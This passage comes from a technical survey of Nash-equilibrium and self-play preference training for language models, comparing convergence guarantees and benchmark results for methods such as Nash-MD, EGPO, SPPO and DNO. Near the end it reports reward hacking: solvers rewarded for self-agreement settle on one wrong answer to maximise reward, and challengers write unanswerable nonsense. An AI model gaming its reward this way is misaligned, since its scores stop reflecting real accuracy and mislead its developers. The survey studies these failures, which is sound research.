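For three responses, the bound guarantees an exploitability of at most one point after about 5,500 steps. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each reply. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 5,500 copies would take about 77 terabytes. Averaging the weights into one model takes far less storage, but a network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the result differs from the average policy. Munos and colleagues tried weight averaging in Nash-EMA, which uses a moving average of past weights as the opponent. In their summarisation test, the averaged model beat the final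 model 66% of the time with one averaging rate and 48% with another.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) therefore treats last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, as the most important requirement for language models.

### A pull towards the reference policy

The KL penalty of the regularised game changes the update to

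log π_next(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y beats π) + constant

Each step now removes a fraction ητ of the policy's log-distance from the reference. This pull toward the reference stops the circling if it is stronger than the outward drift. In the three-way cycle with a uniform reference policy, the update converges near the equilibrium for step sizes below about 8.6 when τ = 0.1, but only below about 1.5 when τ = 0.01.

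In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues also move the opponent towards the reference policy:

π_mix(y) = π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) / Z₁

π_next(y) = π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_mix)) / Z₂

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that each Nash-MD step multiplies the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and adds at most 2η², where η is the step size and τ is the regularisation strength. With a fixed step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. With steps that shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the number of responses, which is unusual among these methods.

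Sampling from π_mix is hard because Z₁ is a sum over all possible texts. In practice, developers approximate it by mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time, but this is slow. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of the language-model tests in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

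### Online IPO and its stability limit

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives a loss that a network can minimise directly. For two responses y and y′, let h be the gap between their log ratios:

h = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)]

Online IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues proposed in 2024, samples both responses from the current policy and minimises

(h − (p − ½)/τ)²

where p is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. With τ = 0.1, the target for h is +5 after a win and −5 after a loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas this loss penalises a gap that is too wide. For a fixed y, the errors average to zero over y′ when log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals P(y beats π)/τ plus a constant, and this is the formula for the regularised equilibrium. The same researchers' variant, IPO-MD, samples the responses from Nash-MD's mixture instead of the current policy.

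Tiapkin and colleagues show that the gradient of Online IPO is the same, up to scaling and clipping, as that of plain self-play, where the model raises the probability of responses that beat its own samples. They prove that the last policy converges if

τ · m ≥ G²

Here G bounds how fast the policy changes as the weights change, and m measures how steep the objective remains when the policy is far from equilibrium. The condition arises because exploitability compares the policy with its best response, which moves whenever the policy does and moves further when the penalty is weak. Noise makes the problem worse, so the proof also requires the number of comparisons per step to grow during training.

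Whether Online IPO becomes unstable below this limit is unsettled. Tiapkin and colleagues write that the condition may be an artefact of their proof, since a similar method that works directly on probabilities doesn't need it. Later in the paper, they say the rise and fall of exploitability in a synthetic game directly demonstrates that the condition is necessary. This claim is too strong, because exploitability can rise temporarily even in a run that converges, as the next example shows.

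### Using the next policy's win rates

The circling proof depends on computing win rates against the old policy. Suppose the update could use the new one:

π_next(y) = π(y) · exp(η · [P(y beats π_next) − ½]) / Z

The middle term in the KL calculation still vanishes. But solving for π(y) and adding up over all responses gives

1/Z = average over π_next of exp(−η[P(y beats π_next) − ½])

This is at least one by Jensen's inequality, so log Z is at most zero and the distance cannot grow. However, π_next appears on both sides, so finding it exactly requires solving a regularised game with π as the reference policy and a penalty of 1/η. Look-ahead, optimistic and moving-anchor methods approximate this step in different ways.

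#### A look-ahead step

Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, and then make the real step from the original position. In EGPO, with θ(y) = log π(y) up to a constant, the two steps are

θ_trial = (1 − ητ) θ + ητ θ_ref + η P(· beats π)

θ_next = (1 − ητ) θ + ητ θ_ref + η P(· beats π_trial)

Without a penalty and with η = 5, the trial step from (50%, 25%, 25%) leads to (49%, 19%, 32%). The real step leads to (45%, 21%, 34%), and the KL distance falls from 0.057 to 0.045. After six steps it is 0.013, compared with 0.232 for the plain update. However, each look-ahead step needs two sets of win rates. Exploitability rises from 2.7 to 3.3 points between the second and third steps, while the KL distance keeps falling. Near the equilibrium, each plain update multiplies this distance by 4/3, each look-ahead update by 7/9 and each exact implicit update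 by 3/4.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, EGPO's distance from the regularised equilibrium falls at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^T. They call this linear convergence because the distance forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Noise in the estimated win rates doesn't change the rate, but it adds an error floor proportional to the noise's variance. For one direction of the KL distance, this floor also grows as 1/τ². Tiapkin and colleagues point out that high accuracy therefore implicitly requires larger batches to reduce the variance.

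The guarantee also requires a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.14, and at that step size the bound halves about every 49 steps. EGPO can also reach the original, unregularised equilibrium to within a chosen error by using a penalty proportional to that error. The number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to 1/error.

In simulated games with exact win rates, EGPO's advantage was largest at the smallest penalty tested, 0.01. At larger penalties, Online IPO did about as well, although Zhou and colleagues cite only an average-iterate guarantee for it. A strong enough penalty may therefore make EGPO's extra step unnecessary.

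Zhou and colleagues also express EGPO through the IPO loss, which avoids a separate inner optimisation at every step. The exact version draws pairs of responses uniformly from all possible texts, almost all of which are gibberish. They therefore approximate uniform sampling by choosing each token from the ten most likely at a high temperature, which makes the less likely tokens more common.

#### Optimistic updates

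Optimistic methods save the extra evaluation by reusing old win rates for the trial step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU):

θ_trial = θ + η P(· beats the previous trial policy)

θ_next = θ + η P(· beats π_trial)

This update has no penalty, so its target is the original equilibrium. The step size η must be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest amount by which any preference probability exceeds one half. In the three-way cycle, L is 0.2, so η must be below 2.5. With η = 2, this update reduces the KL distance to a nearby equilibrium by about 6% per step, while the plain update increases it by about 5%.

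Chen and colleagues prove last-iterate linear convergence after a burn-in period, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Earlier work assumed instead that the equilibrium is unique. The burn-in is needed because a response that is common at equilibrium may start out very rare. At η = 2, a response that beats the current policy 60% of the time becomes about 22% more likely with each step, so if it starts at one in a million, it takes about 70 steps to become common. Until then, the policy can circle among the other responses.

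The bound on the burn-in grows with n² and with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Since ε is at most 1/n, these factors contribute at least n⁸. This still improves on the older bound, which was exponential in log n/ε, and Chen and colleagues believe the true burn-in is shorter. They also cite a 2024 result that optimistic updates can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has just two choices. The two results are compatible because the rate depends on the game.

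The condition on the equilibrium is very restrictive for language. Chen and colleagues show that it forces every response to score exactly one half against every equilibrium policy, so a blank reply or a random string of characters would have to do as well as a good answer. The condition fails whenever one response beats all the others, which is an easy case for the plain update. Their experiments used games with 10 responses, and neural policies with 100. They lacked the resources to test OMWU on a large language model.

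#### A moving anchor

Another way to approximate the implicit step is to solve a game regularised towards a reference policy, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. The regularisation stabilises each game, and updating the reference policy prevents the original one from biasing the final result.

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, calls the anchor a magnet. With anchor π_a, its update is

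π_next(y) = [π(y) · π_a(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y beats π))]^(1/(1 + ητ)) / Z

For a fixed anchor, the distance from the regularised equilibrium is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) at each step. The algorithm periodically replaces the anchor with the current policy. Zhou and colleagues list it as eventually reaching the original equilibrium but give no rate, whereas Chen and colleagues give a number of steps proportional to 1/error². COMAL, another method from 2024, also updates the anchor periodically, but it can use any algorithm to solve the regularised game for each anchor. The solutions approach the original equilibrium if each one is accurate enough.

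Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, keeps the reference policy fixed and adds a moving anchor with its own penalty α. Each inner game then has a total penalty of τ + α, which can satisfy the stability condition even when τ is small. Once the policy stops changing, it matches the moving anchor and the extra penalty vanishes, so the target is still the equilibrium for τ alone. A larger α makes the inner games easier to solve but slows the outer loop. With exact inner solutions, each outer step multiplies the convergence bound by 1/(1 + τ/(2α)), so at α = 10τ the bound halves in about 14 outer steps.

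The practical version doesn't solve separate inner games. It updates the anchor's weights after every gradient step:

anchor weights = (1 − κ) · anchor weights + κ · current weights

Setting κ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 100 gradient steps per inner game. Some attacker–defender training also uses such moving averages to generate samples. In a synthetic game with neural policies, Nash Prox reached lower exploitability than Online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, averaged over 25 runs. The look-ahead step did not stabilise EGPO in this test. The convergence proof covers only the version with separate inner games, so the evidence for the moving-average version is experimental.

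### When the policy never sees the important responses

Most of these analyses assume that the algorithm can measure the win rate of any response. In practice, it learns about a response only after sampling it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show how badly this can go for INPO, a standard method that samples from the current policy and approximates a mirror-descent step in each round. They construct a game in which exploitability stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

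4 × (responses per round) × (rounds + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ))

For τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this means about 900 million samples. For τ = 0.1, it rules out nothing. The inverse penalty probably appears in an exponent because, in the equilibrium formula, an advantage of one quarter in win rate multiplies a response's probability by e^(1/(4τ)). With a small penalty, a response that the reference policy almost never produces can dominate the equilibrium, and the algorithm may never sample it.

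Exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO) removes the exponential term by adding an explorer policy. In each round, it

1. collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each collected response beats the current policy;
2. fits the next policy to these estimates, with an extra term that keeps it close to its own recent samples;
3. chooses a new explorer that samples where the fitted policy could still differ most from some alternative, given the data so far.

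The proof of ENPO's guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the equilibrium, and the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³, reaching about a million in round 100. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the policies or to the best one, and choosing the best requires knowing each policy's exploitability. Nan and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version, DENPO, to which the theorem doesn't apply. With steps eight times larger and the penalty cut to a quarter, INPO fell below its starting model on all four scores from three benchmarks, while DENPO stayed above it. This shows that DENPO is more stable than INPO under these settings, but it doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of the stabilising term.

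INPO improved the same model at a penalty of 0.0025, even though the lower bound at that value implies an impossible number of samples. The worst case therefore doesn't predict what happens on ordinary tasks, though a better benchmark score doesn't establish low exploitability.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, T is the number of steps or rounds and n is the number of responses. "Original" means the game without a KL penalty. A dash means that the analysis described above assumes exact win rates.

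| Method | Equilibrium reached | Policy that converges | Rate | Main assumptions | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | Exploitability about 1/√T | Separate parameter for each response | — |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL distance about 1/T | Separate parameters; shrinking steps | — |
| Online IPO | Regularised | Last | Exploitability about 1/T for one prompt with separate parameters, 1/√T more generally | Penalty above a threshold; well-behaved parameters | Batches must grow |
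| EGPO | Regularised, or original with a small penalty | Last | (1 − ητ)^T; about 1/T for the original game | Separate parameters; step size below about 1/(2n) | Adds a floor; rate unchanged |
| OMWU | Original | Last | Linear after burn-in | An equilibrium that uses every response | — |
| MPO | Regularised; original with a moving anchor | Last | Linear for a fixed anchor | Accurate inner optimisation | — |
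| COMAL | Original | Last | Eventual convergence | Accurate solution of each regularised game | — |
| Proximal method behind Nash Prox | Regularised | Last | Same order as Online IPO | Well-behaved parameters; no minimum penalty | Batches must grow |
| ENPO | Regularised | Best or mixture | Average exploitability about 1/√T | Finite set of policies | Covered, with about t³ comparisons in round t |

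The constants in these convergence rates can matter more than the dependence on T. EGPO's linear rate is faster in T than Nash-MD's 1/T, but its step size shrinks with n, while the constant in Nash-MD's bound does not depend on n.

### Conversations with many turns

So far, each game has ended after one response. In a conversation, an early message affects what the user writes next, and the judge may compare only the finished conversations. Researchers model this as a Markov game. At each turn, the players choose messages based on the current state, which is the conversation history. Those messages and the user's replies determine the next state.

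Judging each message separately can give the wrong equilibrium. Suppose a judge who sees only the opening message prefers a direct answer over a clarifying question 70% of the time, but conversations that open with the question might win 60% of the time when judged in full, because the final answer is better. The equilibrium policy always answers immediately if messages are judged separately, and always asks first if full conversations are judged.

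The remedy is to replace the win rate of a response with the value Q(s, y). This is the probability of eventually winning after sending message y in state s and following the current policy from then on, minus later KL penalties. The mirror-descent update in each state becomes

π_next(y|s) = π(y|s)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y|s)^(ητ) · exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z

The MTPO algorithm of Shani and colleagues (2024) uses an update of this kind. Munos and colleagues report that its last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, but at a speed that depends on one divided by the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy. That number is enormous for long messages. The values also have to come from simulated conversations or a second network, and a single verdict after ten turns reveals little about which message decided it.

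### Finding the equilibrium while sampling

A system can also look for an equilibrium without changing the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes drawing N responses to a prompt, having a preference model compare every pair, and solving the small game defined by those comparisons. The solution gives each response a probability, and the system samples one response using those probabilities. With N = 64, this requires 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

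The paper gives two ways to solve this game. Best-of-Nash finds the equilibrium exactly by linear programming. Nash Mirror Descent uses an optimistic update that applies the same win rates twice:

π′_next(y) = π′(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β) / Z₁

π_next(y) = π′_next(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β) / Z₂

It returns the average policy over all steps. Averaging thousands of networks is impractical, but averaging is trivial here because each policy is a list of N numbers. The method scales better than linear programming as N grows.

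The duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. ε is the preference model's typical error on responses from the base model, and C is a measure of coverage equal to one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. The bounds hold when N is at least about 4C · log(2/ε). The paper also proves that, for small enough errors, no algorithm can improve on εC by more than a constant factor.

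These bounds are uninformative for realistic language models. Even with only ten equally likely responses and a typical error of 0.05, the Best-of-Nash bound is 1.5, but the duality gap cannot exceed 1. C is much larger for open-ended text.

The experiments are more encouraging. With 64 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 63% to 74% in summarisation. On two sets of general requests, it raised the rate from 44% to 69% (HelpSteer2) and from 24% to 49% (UltraFeedback). Nash Mirror Descent scored within about two points of Best-of-Nash. A separate language model judged the answers, and each test used only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. The tests did not measure exploitability. Best-of-Nash also can't recover a good response that the base model almost never produces.

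### Where the assumptions fail for language models

Most of the proofs treat a policy as a table with a separate parameter for each response, so an update can change one response's probability without affecting the relative odds of the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so a step that makes one answer more probable can also change the probabilities of thousands of others. The objective is also no longer convex in the weights. Tiapkin and colleagues replace the table assumption with conditions on how the weights influence the policy. They verify these conditions for simple tables and certain mathematically convenient families, but not for the networks in their experiments.

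EGPO's guarantee also requires a step size that shrinks as the number of possible responses grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, so the step size would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷, far too small to change a model. Real training uses much larger steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why training succeeds or fails. Bounds that depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy have the same problem.

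A training run also has to estimate win rates, using a few sampled opponents and a judge that makes mistakes. Larger batches reduce the sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. Methods with an inner optimisation loop stop that loop early. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, all three methods of this kind, including MPO, failed to converge with ten inner steps, despite an extensive search over settings.

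Most of the guarantees describe behavior over many steps, but real runs can be short. Nan and colleagues trained their language models for three rounds, which may be too few to circle an equilibrium once or to benefit from a better long-run rate. Comparing the final model with much older checkpoints, as well as the most recent one, is a direct way to check for circling, since in the three-way cycle the problem showed up only against older opponents.

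## What self-play preference training does to real language models

Training runs on real models only approximate the update rules above, because they use a few samples per prompt, an imperfect judge and often only three rounds. Some runs use a preference loss, which trains the model on comparisons between outputs. Others use scalar-reward reinforcement learning, where each output receives a numerical score and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

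### One round of training

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a preference loss. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, followed its set-up with two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and used a third of them in each round. A round has five steps:

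1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the responses in pairs. A response's average win rate over the five, counting itself as a tie, serves as the estimate of P(y beats π).
3. The responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores become the winner and the loser.
4. Training moves the model towards the winner and away from the loser.
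5. The checkpoint that PairRM likes best on held-out prompts starts the next round.

Five samples cover very little of what a model can write. A response the model gives once in a hundred attempts is missing from 95% of batches of five. The model also draws the samples once per round and then changes, so they no longer reflect what it would currently write. The network's shared weights also introduce error.

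Three rounds are too few for the average-policy guarantee to be informative. Even in a game with only five responses and exact win rates, the earlier bound √(log n/(2T)) is 0.52 after three rounds, which is above the maximum possible exploitability of 0.5. The guarantee also applies to the average policy, but developers keep a single checkpoint.

### The SPPO loss

SPPO takes the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update, drops the normalising term log Z and fits the rest by least squares. It uses the estimated win rate P̂ against π_t, the policy at the start of the round:

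loss = (log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[P̂(y beats π_t) − ½])²

Each response therefore has its own target, while DPO constrains only the gap between the winner and the loser.

Dropping log Z does little harm when η is small, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues set η to 1,000. A response that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9 and a target log ratio of 400, so its target probability is e⁴⁰⁰ times its current one. That is impossible for any response whose probability starts above e^(−400). Training presumably stops long before the log ratios approach such targets. Until then, the gradient is almost proportional to P̂ − ½, and a round resembles an ordinary policy-gradient step weighted by that difference. The convergence theory for multiplicative weights provides little information about such a run.

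The 2024 scores were strong for their time. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama. The length control is a regression that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses a preference loss. Its theoretical version computes each response's win rate against the current policy, r(y) = P(y beats π_t), and minimises

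−[q log σ(h) + (1 − q) log σ(−h)]

where

q = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

h = β(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)])

The loss is smallest when h equals the difference between the two win rates. This reproduces the multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/β.

The practical version, DNO-Prct, uses the DPO loss instead, which amounts to setting q = 1. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so q cannot exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying the win rates and β by the same constant, which leaves the target policy unchanged. With a constant of 6, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives q = 0.95. They then keep only pairs with a large gap in ratings, for which q = 1 is a tolerable approximation.

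DNO-Prct also adds an answer from a stronger teacher model to the candidates, so training is no longer pure self-play. In 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a 33% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which had also been the teacher and rated the training responses.

### An independent test of DNO

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The runs date from 2024. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and its own answer from 0 to 6 in a single query. Answers scoring at least 5 became winners. Losers had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model's answer beat GPT-4o's. Each round also reused up to 30% of the previous round's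 pairs. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights, so it could reach fewer policies than full training.

GPT-4o also judged the final test, which compared the models' answers with its own and those of the older GPT-4-0613. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate highly rated answers from the dataset, and offline DPO, which trains it on the dataset's existing comparisons. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths in characters. The larger models are Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

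| Model | Llama vs GPT-4o | Llama vs GPT-4-0613 | Llama length | Mistral vs GPT-4o | Mistral vs GPT-4-0613 | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 50.9% | 2,417 | 5.4% | 14.8% | 1,804 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
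| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| Larger model, untrained | 41.4% | 55.2% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 41.8% | 1,464 |

DNO outperformed both baselines on both models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored above the 70-billion-parameter one. The size of DNO's lead depended on the opponent. For Llama, offline DPO achieved 39% of DNO's gain against GPT-4o but 82% against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO, which both ended slightly below the original Llama model, but they draw no conclusion from this because they tuned only the learning rate.

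Each configuration ran once. Switching between the two learning rates tested changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, which is as large as many of the differences in the table.

GPT-4o's several roles are a bigger problem, because a model trained on its answers and ratings may just learn to sound like it. The team tested part of this by replacing GPT-4o as the rater, using Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama run and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral run. The Llama model kept 62% of its gains against GPT-4o, and the Mistral model kept 82%. However, GPT-4o still judged the test, and the team had not recorded which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

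### The game or the fresh samples

The study cannot show that the game produced the gains, because in practice it trains with the DPO loss. Its rater also gives each response a single score, so the preferences within a query can never form a cycle. The study therefore could not test the main advantage of an equilibrium over a reward, which is that it can handle cyclic preferences.

Training the model on comparisons between its own answers was apparently unnecessary. With one sample per prompt, every training pair compared the model's answer with GPT-4o's. This run had only a tenth as many pairs as the run with five samples per prompt, but it scored 44.9% against GPT-4o, compared with 43.9% for the five-sample run.

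The teacher's answers seem more important. Removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, although the two runs used different data and training budgets. Two stricter rules for choosing pairs lowered the length-controlled rate by 6 to 9 points. The raw win rate changed by at most about three points in these tests, while the full method wrote the longest answers, averaging 5,324 characters. The apparent value of each component therefore depends on a length correction that nobody has validated for answers this long.

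Tsai and colleagues identify the missing control, which is to train offline DPO on the round-one pairs for as many updates as the full method receives. If this control matched DNO, resampling in later rounds would add nothing. They also cite 2024 work by Tang and colleagues that attributes the advantage of online over offline training to sampling from the current model.

A comparison of losses in the SPPO set-up slightly strengthens the case that the game-theoretic objective helps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report results for Mistral in which only the loss differs. After one round, the length-controlled win rates were 23.8% for DPO, 23.8% for IPO and 24.8% for SPPO, all well above the original 17.1%. After three rounds they were 22.3%, 20.1% and 28.5%. The choice of loss hardly affected the first round's gain, but only SPPO kept improving. SPPO also differs from DPO in using graded win rates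 and separate targets, either of which could help even if training doesn't approach an equilibrium. On this evidence, fresh samples and a capable rater or teacher explain more of the gains than the game-theoretic objective does.

### Overconfident wins between near-identical answers

SPPO treats the judge's estimated win rates as exact targets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared PairRM's judgments with the similarity of the responses, measured by a separate text-embedding model. PairRM often gave one response a decisive win even when their similarity exceeded 0.9 (identical texts score 1). The loss then trains the model to strongly favor one response over the other, based on differences that may be noise.

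Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the win rate towards one half as similarity S rises:

P_new = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½)

When the similarity S is 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 shrinks to 0.54, which cuts the training target from 400 to 40. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of the winner and loser apart. If the shrinkage is applied to every pair, the game stays constant-sum and no majority is reversed, so a Condorcet winner remains one unless S is exactly 1. However, the shrinkage changes the equilibrium probabilities when preferences form a cycle.

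SPPO's reported failure is real but small. On Llama, its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between rounds one and three. Its average on MT-Bench, 80 two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10, fell from 8.01 to 7.93. Its AlpacaEval score rose over the same rounds, and on Mistral both the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores rose. The paper calls the Llama result a "severe performance collapse", which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points without repeated runs. S-SPPO improved on Llama, from 30.0 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard and from 8.03 to 8.22 on MT-Bench.

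The explanation for the decline has weaker support. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SPPO reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval. Adding only the shrinkage raised this to 46.2%, adding only the representation term raised it to 45.2%, and adding both raised it to 47.5%. But of the three benchmarks, this ablation uses AlpacaEval, the only one on which SPPO never declined. The SPPO figures also come from its published checkpoints, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gap.

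Embedding models can also miss a decisive difference, such as a single "not" or a changed sign in an equation. In that case S-SPPO learns too little from a useful comparison. S-SPPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SPPO scored 78.2%, so there was no sign of harm on that test.

### Hard prompts and the easiest 30%

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the loss. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of its own answers using DPO, a preference loss. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers, as ranked by a reward model that gives each answer one score. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the average score of ten sampled answers, with a low average meaning a hard prompt.

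One experiment compared a model trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with three models trained on equally large random samples of the remaining prompts. For Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 before preference training, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1% to 24.2% with the hard prompts and to 29.5% on average with the easier ones. Mistral reached 26.0% with the hard prompts and 28.6% with the easier ones. The stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed almost no gap, at 34.3% and 34.8%.

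Several remedies failed on Tulu. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for the full set in random order. Choosing the winners for hard prompts from 20 samples gave 33% to 34%. Taking those winners from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4% in one setting and 26.1% in another, so a lack of good winning answers doesn't explain the problem.

Discarding most of the prompts helped. Training on only the easiest 30% raised Tulu's AlpacaEval score to 38.9%, while a random 30% gave 33.5%. Mistral rose from 29.2% on the full set to 31.4%. But Xiao and colleagues found that 30% was the best cut-off by testing different values on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark they used to report the gain. Arena-Hard is a fairer test, and the gains there were smaller. Tulu rose from 38.8 to 40.1 and Mistral from 21.2 to 23.1.

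These averages do not show how the model's answers to the discarded prompts changed. An opponent who can choose the prompt would look for prompts the model answers badly, so a training set that omits them could raise the average without fixing that weakness.

### When the model sets its own tasks

A model can also write its own prompts, with one role setting tasks and another solving them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles. The task-setter wrote a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicted the output. They used scalar-reward reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more probable.

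They varied three parts of the system:

- The solver earned its reward either for the true output or for agreement with its other attempts. In the second case, an answer that 12 of 16 attempts shared earned 12/16, whether or not it was correct.
- The task-setter earned more when the solver failed more often. Failure meant missing either the true output or the output that the task-setter itself had claimed.
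- A filter, when on, ran each program twice and admitted only those that finished and gave the same output both times.

The table shows final accuracy. The last column is for a simple artificial language whose programs always output exactly one integer. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Task-setter's reference | Python | Artificial language |
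|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, the outcome depended far more on the filter than on the reward. Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Within about 200 steps, its reward exceeded its true accuracy by close to 100 points. The solver rewarded for true outputs also failed, because the training pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, which made the "true" output arbitrary.

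The reward does matter in the artificial language, where programs cannot be ambiguous. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse. Checking the tasks protected training better than checking the answers, but the filter is itself an external check because it executes the programs, so the result doesn't mean that a model can do without external checks.

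Pu and colleagues also report that, with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, collapse came sooner when the task-setter used true outputs rather than claimed ones. They suggest that the cleaner tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. But on the artificial language, final scores were higher with true outputs (38%) than with claimed ones (18%), so the effect may be limited to the speed of collapse on Python.

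A filter that lets some failing programs through can do damage that test scores don't show. When the filter admitted 5% of the failing programs, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter admitted 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several tests was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

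In another run, a 5% leak that began after 150 clean steps reduced accuracy to 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter. The same leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Even under the strict filter, progress stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of new tasks qualified for the pool.

### What Language Self-Play needed

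Open-ended requests have no program to execute, so this kind of filter can't be used. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead. It trains Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scalar-reward reinforcement learning, using one model as both Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes a request, the Solver gives several answers, and a reward model scores them. The Solver maximises the score and the Challenger minimises the average score, so the basic game is zero-sum.

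A Challenger can win this game by writing nonsense that nobody could answer well. A KL penalty towards the original model discouraged meaningless text, but play still degenerated in some runs. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore used the original model to grade each exchange from 0 to 7 and added that grade to both players' rewards. The Challenger now gained from clear requests that allowed good answers, and the game was no longer zero-sum.

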